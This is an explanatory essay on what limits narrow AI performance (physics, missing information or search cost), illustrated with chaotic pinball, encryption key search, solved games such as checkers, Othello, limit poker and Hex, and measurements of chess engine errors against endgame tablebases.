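# What limits how good a narrow AI system can get: physical law, information or search

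## What a performance ceiling is and what can set it

A narrow AI system performs one task, such as playing chess, predicting a protein's shape or forecasting the weather. Machines now do some of these tasks better than any person, which raises the question of how much better they could get. The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any system could reach on it under stated conditions. The headroom is the distance between that ceiling and present performance, human or machine. Mathematicians have proved the ceiling for a few games, but for other tasks researchers have had to measure or estimate it. What sets the ceiling varies by task. It can be the thrust of a motor, a missing measurement or a calculation too long for any computer.

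Much of the interest in performance ceilings comes from people trying to forecast superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Nobody has a superintelligence to study, but chess engines have been far better than human players for years, and in 2023 several writers publicly debated what we can learn from chess about superintelligence.

### The dispute of 2023

Ted Sanders started from physics in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023), where ANI means artificial narrow intelligence and AGI means artificial general intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would still need an energy industry, and that its heat engines would have the same efficiency limit as ours. It would have to optimise its inventions against the same physical laws, so they would probably look familiar to human engineers.

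His evidence was AlphaZero, a program presented by the AI company DeepMind in 2017 that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. After less than a day of training, it beat Stockfish, the leading engine of the time. Sanders would have bet his life savings that it would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. But it also rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could follow most of its moves. By Sanders's count, it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. He also expected a grandmaster to beat it reliably if it started without its queen, a prediction that engine builders have since tested. He applied the lesson to fusion power, arguing that a superintelligent designer would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments to learn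 what the simulations had missed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Sanders had left out the obvious objection, which is that the weaker mind fares worse in more complicated and poorly understood domains. Yudkowsky put tic-tac-toe at one end of the range, because a short program can hold any superintelligence to a draw. He put a war between present-day Russia and the Earth of the 11th century at the other end, because tanks would win the war for Russia even though both sides belong to the same species. He placed chess between the two, much closer to tic-tac-toe.

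The Russian example is weaker than it looks because it combines skill with a thousand years of accumulated factories and fuel. Another commenter proposed a fairer version, in which 200 people bring only modern knowledge, and found their victory much less obvious. The same commenter thought that returns to intelligence might run out sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one. Neither side had a measurement, but Matt Clancy suggested a way to get one. Players often say that Go has a much larger space of strategies than chess, so if Go programs found more ideas that humans had missed, that would support Yudkowsky's side. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, David Manheim similarly distinguishes between superhuman play that stays mostly understandable, as in chess, and play that can grow past all understanding. He suspects that the domain determines which of these happens.

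In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) pointed out that there can be little room to outperform humans for two different reasons. A task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it can be so hard that nobody, however intelligent, could do it well, so the ceiling itself is low. Their candidates for a low ceiling were predictions about chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time.

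A companion piece by Heninger (2023) works out a case in full. Take a frictionless pinball table with three round disks in a triangle, and ask how long anyone could predict the ball's path as it bounces between them. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, the curve of the disk turns that small offset into a small error in angle, and the error in angle widens as the ball travels on to the next disk. With disks of radius R and a gap of L between them, each bounce multiplies the offset by at least 2L/R. For R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm the factor is 5, so that

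uncertainty after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting uncertainty.

If the ball's starting position is uncertain by the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out a usefully better start, because pinning down the position more tightly makes the velocity less certain. Improving the precision ten thousand times, from a thousandth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by fewer than six bounces. Heninger and Johnson call this slow gain from better instruments a logarithmic return.

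The calculation is sound, but it limits something narrower than skill at pinball, as Heninger concedes. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that bring it back, so they spend little time in the chaotic part of the table. On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter replied that a good planner would make plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. The commenter also objected that the post had merged two separate claims, since a machine can fall well short of omniscience and still have ample room to surpass humans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same argument, applied to humans, would show that people cannot plan either. On this view, chaos theory does not settle how much regularity is left in the world for a better mind to find.

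A performance ceiling depends on exactly how the task is stated. Heninger proved that the ceiling is low for predicting where the ball will be after 15 bounces, but scoring as many points as possible on the same table may have a very high one.

### The limits and how they stack

Three kinds of limit can hold down a system's true performance. A physical limit is a ceiling set by the laws of nature, such as the thrust a motor can produce or the energy computing requires. An information limit is set by the information the system can get, however much it computes. A search limit is a shortfall that occurs when that information determines the answer but finding it takes too much computation.

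They fit together in a chain:

score with limited computation ≤ best score on the information held ≤ best score with full information ≤ best score the task allows

"Score" here means the average over many attempts, since a lucky guess can beat any bound once. The first inequality holds because a system with unlimited computation can imitate any system with less, so it can do at least as well. The gap between the two sides is the search limit. The second holds because a system can ignore extra information that doesn't help, and the gap there is the information limit. The last term is the top of the scoring scale, such as a win in every game or a lap time of zero. A drone with complete information and unlimited computation would still need time to accelerate, and the resulting gap is the physical limit. In board games, the rules create this gap instead of physics, so a perfect tic-tac-toe player,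 for example, can only draw against another perfect player.

Each gap needs a different remedy. A faster computer narrows the first gap but not the second, which takes a better thermometer or a new experiment. Neither more computing nor better measurement helps a drone whose motors already run at full thrust.

The pinball table shows that one kind of limit can result from another. The player lacks information, since the path follows from simple geometry once the starting point is known. But quantum mechanics prevents anyone from ever knowing the starting point well enough. Other information limits last only until a better instrument is available.

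A measurement ceiling is different because it limits the reported score without limiting the system's ability. It is the score at which errors in the reference answers hide any further improvement. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five of them. A flawless system scores 95. A system that scores 97 has reproduced some of the key's mistakes, but anyone comparing only the scores would rank it above the flawless one. Scores on such a test level off near 95 whether or not systems could still improve at the task.

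### Two ways for a code to be safe

Code-breaking shows the difference between an information limit and a search limit about as clearly as any task can, because the attacker has the same aim in both cases but fails for different reasons.

In a one-time pad, the sender and the receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine it with the message letter by letter, and never use it again. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts five letters. One key turns them into NORTH, another equally likely key turns them into SOUTH, and the same is true for every other five-letter text. The interception therefore gives her no reason to change her beliefs about the message, or in symbols, P(message | intercepted text) = P(message). Even an infinitely fast computer could only list all possible messages, with no way to choose among them. The whole shortfall is in the second gap of the chain, and because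 this is a theorem, no future discovery about algorithms will change it.

Most everyday encryption uses a short key over and over. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. An attacker who has a reasonable length of encrypted text and knows what some of it says has, in practice, enough information to determine the key, because a wrong key turns the text into gibberish. In principle, she could find the right one by trying them all. Here the second gap is practically zero, and the shortfall is in the first.

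How long is the search? One way to get a feeling for it is to ask what it would cost in energy, and for that there is a physical law. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

Q ≥ kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, gives the reason. Erasure takes two possible states of a memory, 0 and 1, and merges them into one. The laws of motion underneath never merge states, so the lost distinction has to turn up somewhere else, normally as heat in the environment. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put the minimum at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and present-day computers about a billion times above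 it. Experiments support the bound. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory out of a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two wells, and measured the heat each time they reset it. The slower they went, the closer the average came to kT ln 2, and there it levelled off.

Now suppose that testing a key costs the erasure of just one bit, which is absurdly generous to the attacker. Then trying every key takes

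1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 3.4 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun puts out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use up its entire output for some 3 × 10²² years, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this argument famous in a 1996 textbook, which Schneier (2009) quotes at length in *The Doghouse*. He assumed an ideal computer running at 3.2 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, where each bit takes about a hundredth as much energy. The Sun's output for a year would then be enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values, and the energy from a typical supernova would be enough for a 219-bit counter.

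The result depends strongly on the length of the key. For 128 bits, the same multiplication gives about 10¹⁸ joules, which the Sun emits in under three billionths of a second, so the thermodynamic minimum is no obstacle. The shorter key is still secure because real machines use far more energy than the minimum and the attacker would have to build and run an impossible number of them.

Even at 256 bits the bound is not absolute, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and a computation does not have to erase any. Bennett explains that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a sequence of reversible steps, as long as it keeps a copy of its input. Suitable hardware could then in principle run those steps with a dissipation per step that tends to zero as the machine slows down. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports an experiment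 of this type, in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and lost much less than kT ln 2. Goldberg raised this objection to Schneier's textbook in a 2001 mailing list message, *septillion operations per second*.

The objection is correct, but the key is still safe from an attacker who tries every possible key. Reversible computing saves energy by running slowly, and the search would already take too long. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need more than 10⁵¹ years.

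A cleverer method is the more serious worry. The arithmetic assumes that the attacker tries the keys one after another, but as Schneier notes, the point of attacking a cipher is to find a shortcut. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have none. A search limit of this kind depends on the best method known so far, and one good idea can lower it suddenly. The one-time pad has no such weakness. For a forecaster, the most useful difference between the two kinds of limit is that an information limit lasts until somebody obtains new information, while a search limit can be overcome by faster hardware, and often is overcome by a better algorithm long before that hardware arrives.

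### When data and computation can replace each other

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay in Understanding AI, roughly separates tasks limited by search from tasks limited by information. Its author, Timothy B. Lee, is a journalist with a master's degree in computer science. He writes that chess has perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a chess program stronger. Translating a document or running an organisation, he argues, depends at least as much on knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 180 more, because they contain little that she does not already know. Lee also recalls that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and trials like that can go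 only as fast as the physical work in the workshop.

One of Lee's readers replied that chess was never as purely computational as Lee suggested. As a student, Lee had helped write a chess program that counted a rook as five points and a queen as nine. Those values aren't in the rules. People learned them over many games and typed them in, so they are knowledge in Lee's sense. AlphaZero later learned what the pieces were worth by playing against itself, without being given those values.

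AlphaZero could substitute computation for data in this way because the rules of chess are completely known. Anyone who has the rules can generate as many valid games as their computing power allows. Data can also substitute for computation. A program with limited time to calculate can use a library of past games, which stores the results of calculation that others have already done. Edison made the same substitution when he looked for a lasting filament. The behaviour of a glowing wire follows from physics, so in principle he could have calculated which material would last. He had neither the theory nor the machines to do that, so he ran 1,600 experiments instead.

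When the governing law is known, a system's limit often can't be put down to information alone or search alone, because the system could compute the fact it lacks with more time or look it up with more data. If it improves after getting a new dataset, information may seem to have been the bottleneck, but a hardware upgrade could produce the same improvement and suggest that search was, and both conclusions could be right. This is true even of the 256-bit key, since an attacker who steals those 32 bytes of data no longer has to search for them.

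Given the law that governs a system, computation can replace data on how the system behaves, but it can't replace data on the system's present state when nothing the attacker or forecaster has determines that state. On the pinball table, the law is known and the calculation is trivial, but no amount of simulation will reveal where this particular ball started, to the last atom. The key of a one-time pad is the extreme case, because its makers chose it at random so that nobody could work it out from anything else.

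### Measuring the distance between players

Most games have no natural scale of skill like a lap time or a percentage of correct answers, so players measure themselves against each other. The usual tool is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players gives the expected score between them. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

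E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

In late 2023, Understanding AI listed Stockfish at 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2839. Dividing the 706-point difference by 400 gives 1.765, and 10 to the power of 1.765 is about 58, so Stockfish's expected score is 58/59, or 98.3%. Over 100 games Carlsen could expect 1.7 points, perhaps from three draws and no wins. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses a higher rating for the engine, 3700, against Carlsen's record of 2882, and gives odds of about 100 to 1, which agrees with the formula. These figures need a little caution because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines and human ratings from games against people, so the two scales are not firmly aligned.

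The Elo scale has no maximum. Its formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. Stockfish's rating of 3545 therefore measures its strength relative to its opponents, but not its distance from perfect play, which could be 50 points higher or 1,000. Measuring that distance requires an opponent known to play perfectly, which exists only for solved games.

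## Solved games: checkers, Othello, limit poker and small-board Hex

### How a game program chooses a move

A program for a board game has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and the program's answers to those replies, which together form a branching structure called a game tree. With b legal moves in a typical position, looking d moves ahead produces about bᵈ positions, so 8 legal moves and ten moves of look-ahead give about a billion. The search therefore has to stop long before the end of the game, and the evaluation function estimates how good each position is where it stops. The program then works backwards from those estimates, assuming that each side will choose whatever is best for itself.

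Alpha-beta search skips much of the tree without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is now examining another. If the opponent has a winning reply to the second move, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies. A full search d moves deep, with b choices at each move, covers about b^d positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues explain in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that alpha-beta search needs only about b^(d/2) in the best case, the square root of the full number. This requires examining the best moves first, so a program that predicts them well can search about twice as far ahead on the same computer.

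AlphaZero learns its evaluation function through self-play, in a loop that Jones (2021) describes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. At first both outputs are random. During each training game, a tree search starts from the network's move probabilities and examines positions further ahead, so it usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. The program then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats until the program plays far better than people.

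### What counts as a solution

Even a very good evaluation is an estimate. To solve a game, researchers have to replace estimates with proven results. They distinguish three degrees of success.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play is known but the way to achieve it is not. Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy with an extra stone on the board. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy on a board of any size. The argument doesn't show what the winning moves are, and for large boards nobody knows them.

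A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise, including those reached only through bad play.

A player with a weak solution will never do worse than the proven result, but may fail to punish a mistake. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, a 2014 paper on a board game that is also a draw, points out that in many drawn positions one side is a single small mistake away from losing. A program that steers towards such positions will beat people more often than one that accepts any draw, so the two would earn different Elo ratings against humans even though both play perfectly. Perfect play therefore sets the maximum score only against a perfect opponent, and the best possible score against fallible opponents depends on the mistakes they make.

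### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ legal positions. The University of Alberta group that solved the game began work in 1989 and announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

They worked from both ends of the game. They started at the end by listing every position with one piece on the board, which is a trivial win. They then solved every position with two pieces, each of which must lead either to a one-piece position they had already solved or to a repetition, and continued up to ten pieces. The finished database holds the results of 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. A second program searched forwards from the opening until it reached a position in the database, which happens fairly soon because the rules of checkers force players to capture when they can.

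Computers improved enormously over the course of the checkers project. At its peak in 1992, the project used more than 200 processors at once, but the group gave up in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, they recomputed in a month the eight-piece database that had originally taken seven years. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million in the game. To prove that checkers is a draw, they needed only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. They had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

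Human experts turned out to play checkers almost perfectly. Grandmasters had conjectured for decades that the game was a draw, and when Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human analysis. Marion Tinsley, whom they call the greatest player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. His human opponents may have missed chances to beat him, so the record somewhat overstates how well he played. Chinook, the group's checkers program, was much stronger than any person by 1996, eleven years before the group proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

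Othello is larger than checkers, with about 10²⁸ positions. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Takizawa (2023) reports in a preprint, *Othello is Solved*, that the game is also a draw, as expert players had predicted. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images once, and used the Othello program Edax to estimate the result of each. From these he chose 2,587 positions whose results, if the estimates were right, would together prove a draw from the start. To check them, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The searches visited about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all, which would have taken a single 3-gigahertz processor core some 1,300 years at the speed he gives for Edax.

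Much of that effort went into positions in which one side already seemed clearly ahead. A program built only to play well can skip these because its estimate is nearly always right, but a proof requires checking every one to the end. Proving that play is perfect can therefore take far more work than playing perfectly, and programs for an unsolved game may already be close to perfect play.

Computer proofs on this scale could contain errors from faulty hardware or software. Both teams argue that a stray error would almost certainly not change the final result, and Takizawa has published his code and raw results so that others can check them.

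### Why poker has an average as its ceiling

Both players see the whole board in checkers and Othello, but each poker player has hidden cards, so even a perfect player can't guarantee the result of a hand.

A simplified game shows what perfect play means in poker. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Anna draws a card that is equally likely to beat Ben's or lose to it, and only she sees it. She can bet one more chip or leave the pot as it is. If she bets, Ben must either match the bet or give up the pot. If Anna bets only when she has the winning card, Ben will give up every time she bets, and she will break even in the long run. She does better by also betting with a third of her losing cards, chosen at random. Ben's best response is to match two bets out of three, also at random. Anna then gains an average of one third of a chip per hand, and neither of them can do better by changing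 strategy alone. In any single hand, though, she may win or lose up to two chips.

Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and the average result it produces is the value of the game. Here the value is a loss of a third of a chip per hand for Ben, and it comes entirely from not seeing Anna's card. If the card lay face up, he would match all her bluffs, give up against her winning cards and break even. While it is hidden, no amount of computation can recover the loss.

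Real poker works on the same principle but has far more situations. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced that they had "essentially weakly solved" two-player Texas hold'em with bet sizes fixed by the rules.

The limit poker program Cepheus learned by playing against itself. After each round, it calculated how much more it would have won on average by taking each alternative action at every decision, then chose the better actions more often. Its average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

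Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that the game has more than 10¹⁴ information sets, which are situations as one player sees them, based on that player's own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. A naive program would have needed 262 tebibytes of storage, so the team compressed the data. They ran 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 processor-years.

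Heads-up limit hold'em is only "essentially" solved because the strategy is still very slightly beatable. A blog post on the result, *UofA CPRG Solves Heads-Up Fixed Limit Hold'em*, notes that it would be extremely hard to tell the strategy from its best possible opponent by watching them play. The computation also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage, so a perfect player who never dealt would lose money to another perfect player. The solution doesn't cover games with three or more players, or games in which players choose their bet sizes.

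### Hex: how strength grows until it reaches the ceiling

When a perfect opponent is available, researchers can measure how much computation it takes to reach perfect play. Jones did this for Hex, which gets steadily harder as the board grows. Using AlphaZero's method, Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against each other. The older program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set its rating at zero and measured how far below it every other player rated.

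The curves had the same shape on every board. With very little training, the programs played no better than chance. The best achievable strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until it levelled off at zero, where the best programs scored evenly against MoHex. On the 9 × 9 board, random play was about 2,000 points below perfect play, so closing that gap took roughly four tenfold increases.

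Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from the 3 × 3 board to the 9 × 9 board takes six such steps, so the computation grows by a factor of 7⁶, or nearly 120,000. Even so, the fastest program reached almost perfect play on the largest board in about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

In the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. Jones mentions a simple model that gives the same figure, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. Hex skill might amount to having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though Jones treats the agreement as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

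The programs' ratings against each other rose by 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation until the curve began to bend. For most of that rise, the ratings gave no sign of how close the programs were to perfect play. Jones could still predict the curves for large boards from those for small ones, and the predictions became more accurate with each board size included. This worked because the boards belonged to one family of tasks and MoHex provided a fixed rating for perfect play. If the computation needed kept growing sevenfold with each step in board size up to 19 × 19, perfect play there would take about 280 million times as much as on 9 × 9, but nobody has a perfect player to check this against.

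A program can also use computation during play, by searching a larger tree before each move. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search during play, down to the point where the program hardly searched at all. Training can replace search because both improve the choice of move, but search during play has to cover only the position on the board, while training has to cover every position that might come up.

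In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments with Connect Four, which has a perfect solver, and Pentago, which has a nearly perfect one. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of training computation, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). All three games are small and have simple rules, so the pattern may not hold for every game.

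### What the number of positions can and cannot settle

Chess and Go are much larger than any of the games above. To estimate the number of legal chess positions, Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴*, defined a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that was certain to include all the legal ones. He drew two million at random and, with the help of others, found that about 5.5% were legal. For Go, *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, which has 171 digits.

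How much energy would it take to visit every position once? Suppose that each visit costs the erasure of a single bit at room temperature, for which Landauer's principle sets a minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by the number of positions gives the following:

| Game | Legal positions | Minimum energy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 joules | Weakly solved, draw |
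| Othello | about 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ joules | Weakly solved, draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ joules | Unsolved |
| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁴⁹ joules | Unsolved |

The thermodynamic minimum energy for solving chess is about what the Sun emits in four thousandths of a second. Today's computers use about a billion times that minimum, so they would need six weeks of the Sun's entire output. Nobody could build a machine to solve chess today, but thermodynamics does not forbid it.

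For Go, no source of energy would be enough to visit every position. The universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016). Converting all of them into energy would yield around 10⁷⁰ joules, too little by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁰. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would not make the search possible either, because every atom would have had to visit about 5 × 10⁷² positions a second since the Big Bang.

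Physics therefore rules out listing the positions of Go, but this limit doesn't determine how well anyone can play the game. Go-Moku, or five in a row, is an example. On its usual 15 × 15 board, each of the 225 points is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3²²⁵ arrangements, or about 10¹⁰⁷. Even if only one in a trillion were legal, visiting them all would take more energy than the universe contains. Yet Victor Allis had solved Go-Moku by 1994, and a program can demonstrate the first player's win. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the size of a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves in it. Go-Moku has a huge number of positions, but the right moves are comparatively easy to find.

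Tromp and Farnebäck counted 10¹⁷⁰ positions without listing them all. Their program moved across the board one point at a time and grouped together all partial positions that could be completed in the same ways, so it visited only a tiny fraction of the positions it counted.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who solved checkers, and Takizawa, who solved Othello, all thought chess would be much harder. Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without some new technology. Takizawa suggests that it may be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

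### Do complexity theorems limit skill?

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply it to a game, mathematicians imagine an n × n board and let n increase. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980 that Go is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Aviezri Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go with the basic rule against repetition. Any method that finds the winner from every position in either game must therefore take time that grows exponentially as the board gets larger, whereas no one has proved that everyday ciphers are secure.

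*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern Branwen, argues against the conclusion some writers have drawn from results of this kind, that AI will hit a limit. Chess and Go are hard in exactly this sense, and machines already play both far better than people. One of the writers Branwen answers is Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who work on them need never fear running out of work. *AI-completeness*, a post on a mathematics mailing list, adds that with a suitable bound on size, chess and Go belong to a higher complexity class than proving theorems, so if the class decided what machines could do, they should have mastered theorem-proving first.

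Gwern gives several reasons why the theorems are a poor guide to practical skill. They concern exact answers in the worst case, while a player needs only good answers in the positions that occur. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also intractable in theory, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so two players can face the same exponential growth while one calculates a million times faster. And a small advantage on each move can add up to near-certain victory. Gwern's example is a chess engine that scores 94% against Magnus Carlsen in single games. If that score were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

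A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Complexity no bar to AI*, objected that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the complexity of finding an approximate answer in a typical case. Gwern's examples are compatible with that. They show that a worst-case theorem can't establish a low limit on performance, but how large an advantage a better player can gain still depends on the task. The argument from small advantages also requires an opponent who makes mistakes, since even a player with unlimited computation would never beat one who follows the checkers proof.

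## Chess engines

Jones could test Hex engines against a perfect player, but nobody has one for chess, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how far engines are from perfect play. They check engines in the few endings that have exact solutions, play engines against copies of themselves that search for longer, and count how many games end in draws.

Most of the evidence concerns two engines. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero, uses a large neural network to judge a fairly small number of positions. Stockfish examines far more positions and judges each one more crudely, and since version 12 it has used a small, fast neural network to do so. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that to play as well as Leela did with 400 positions per move, Stockfish needed about 81,000 with its network and about 4.1 million with its older, hand-written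 evaluation function. The learned evaluation therefore reduced the number of positions Stockfish needed by a factor of about fifty.

Stockfish searches deeply by taking shortcuts. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan explains how engines of this type work. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. Alpha-beta search with good move ordering cuts the growth of the tree to a factor of about 6 per ply (one move by one player). Engines then search only the most promising moves to full depth, and they abandon a line early if the losing side would still be losing after an extra turn. These shortcuts bring the factor below 2. At a depth of 30 plies, a factor of 6 would mean about 2 × 10²³ positions, while a factor of 2 means about a billion. Because of the shortcuts, the engine can overlook a quiet winning move until it has searched much deeper than the win itself.

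### Solved endings as an answer key

Chess has endgame databases, called tablebases, like the one for checkers. They give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced a free seven-piece set on the chess site Lichess. It covers about 424 trillion positions.

Even an ending with four pieces can be too hard for a strong human player. In king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen usually wins, and the rules allow it 50 moves to capture the rook. With perfect play, it never needs more than 31. Regan recounts that in 1978 Ken Thompson, who had computed this ending for his chess machine Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against the computer. Browne failed at his first attempt, but after extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on move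 50.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to mark Leela's moves. They gave it all the non-trivial positions with three pieces and with several sets of four, and counted a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win still counted as correct. They tested a fully trained network and one from early in training, each with and without a search of 400 positions. Adding up their counts for about 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these error rates:

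| Network | No search | 400 positions of search |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The lowest rate is about one mistake in 29,000 positions. With three pieces on the board, the fully trained network with search made no mistakes.

The remaining mistakes came in positions where a move's consequences appeared only many moves later. Leela's search repeatedly follows the move with the best combination of average evaluation so far and a bonus for moves the network ranks highly but the search has seldom tried. If the network misjudges the positions just after a move, the search has to look past them before the average becomes accurate. In one winning position, Leela initially chose a king move that only drew, and it found a winning move after searching about 12,000 positions. In another, the network by itself chose the winning pawn move, but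 a short search replaced it with a move that did not win. Leela returned permanently to the pawn move only after searching about 2,700 positions.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1. Without search, Stockfish's network made errors in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. Stockfish's network did worst in drawn positions of queen against rook, where it chose a losing move almost one time in ten. A search of 400 positions sharply reduced both engines' errors, and Leela made fewer than Stockfish in the four groups of positions tested.

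This comparison measures what the networks have learned, but it is a poor guide to how well Stockfish plays. The researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, hundreds of points below its full strength. Stockfish can also search nearly 8 million positions a second on a four-core computer from 2020, so 400 positions take it about a twenty-thousandth of a second. Leela gets much more out of 400 positions, as the ratio of 400 to 81,000 shows.

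*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) summarising this research, concludes that programs of AlphaZero's type are not close to perfect. The endgame mistakes support this conclusion, but only for small searches. The talk also gives a simpler proof that such programs are imperfect. When one plays itself from the starting position, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play from one position always leads to the same result, so at least one side must have made a mistake. This proof doesn't show how much the mistakes weaken its play.

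Giving an engine the tablebases during play and measuring how many Elo points it gains shows how much it loses without them. According to *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, the six-piece tables added about 15 points to Stockfish versions 6 to 8 but only 2.7 to version 15. The gain fell when Stockfish adopted its neural network. For Stockfish 17.1, Uski, in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, reports a gain of 1.26 ± 1.46 points over 50,000 games, so the true gain could be zero. Uski (2025), in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, relays another test, which found a gain of 1.77 ± 1.53 points. He says the engine had seven-piece tables, though another forum member thought they covered only six.

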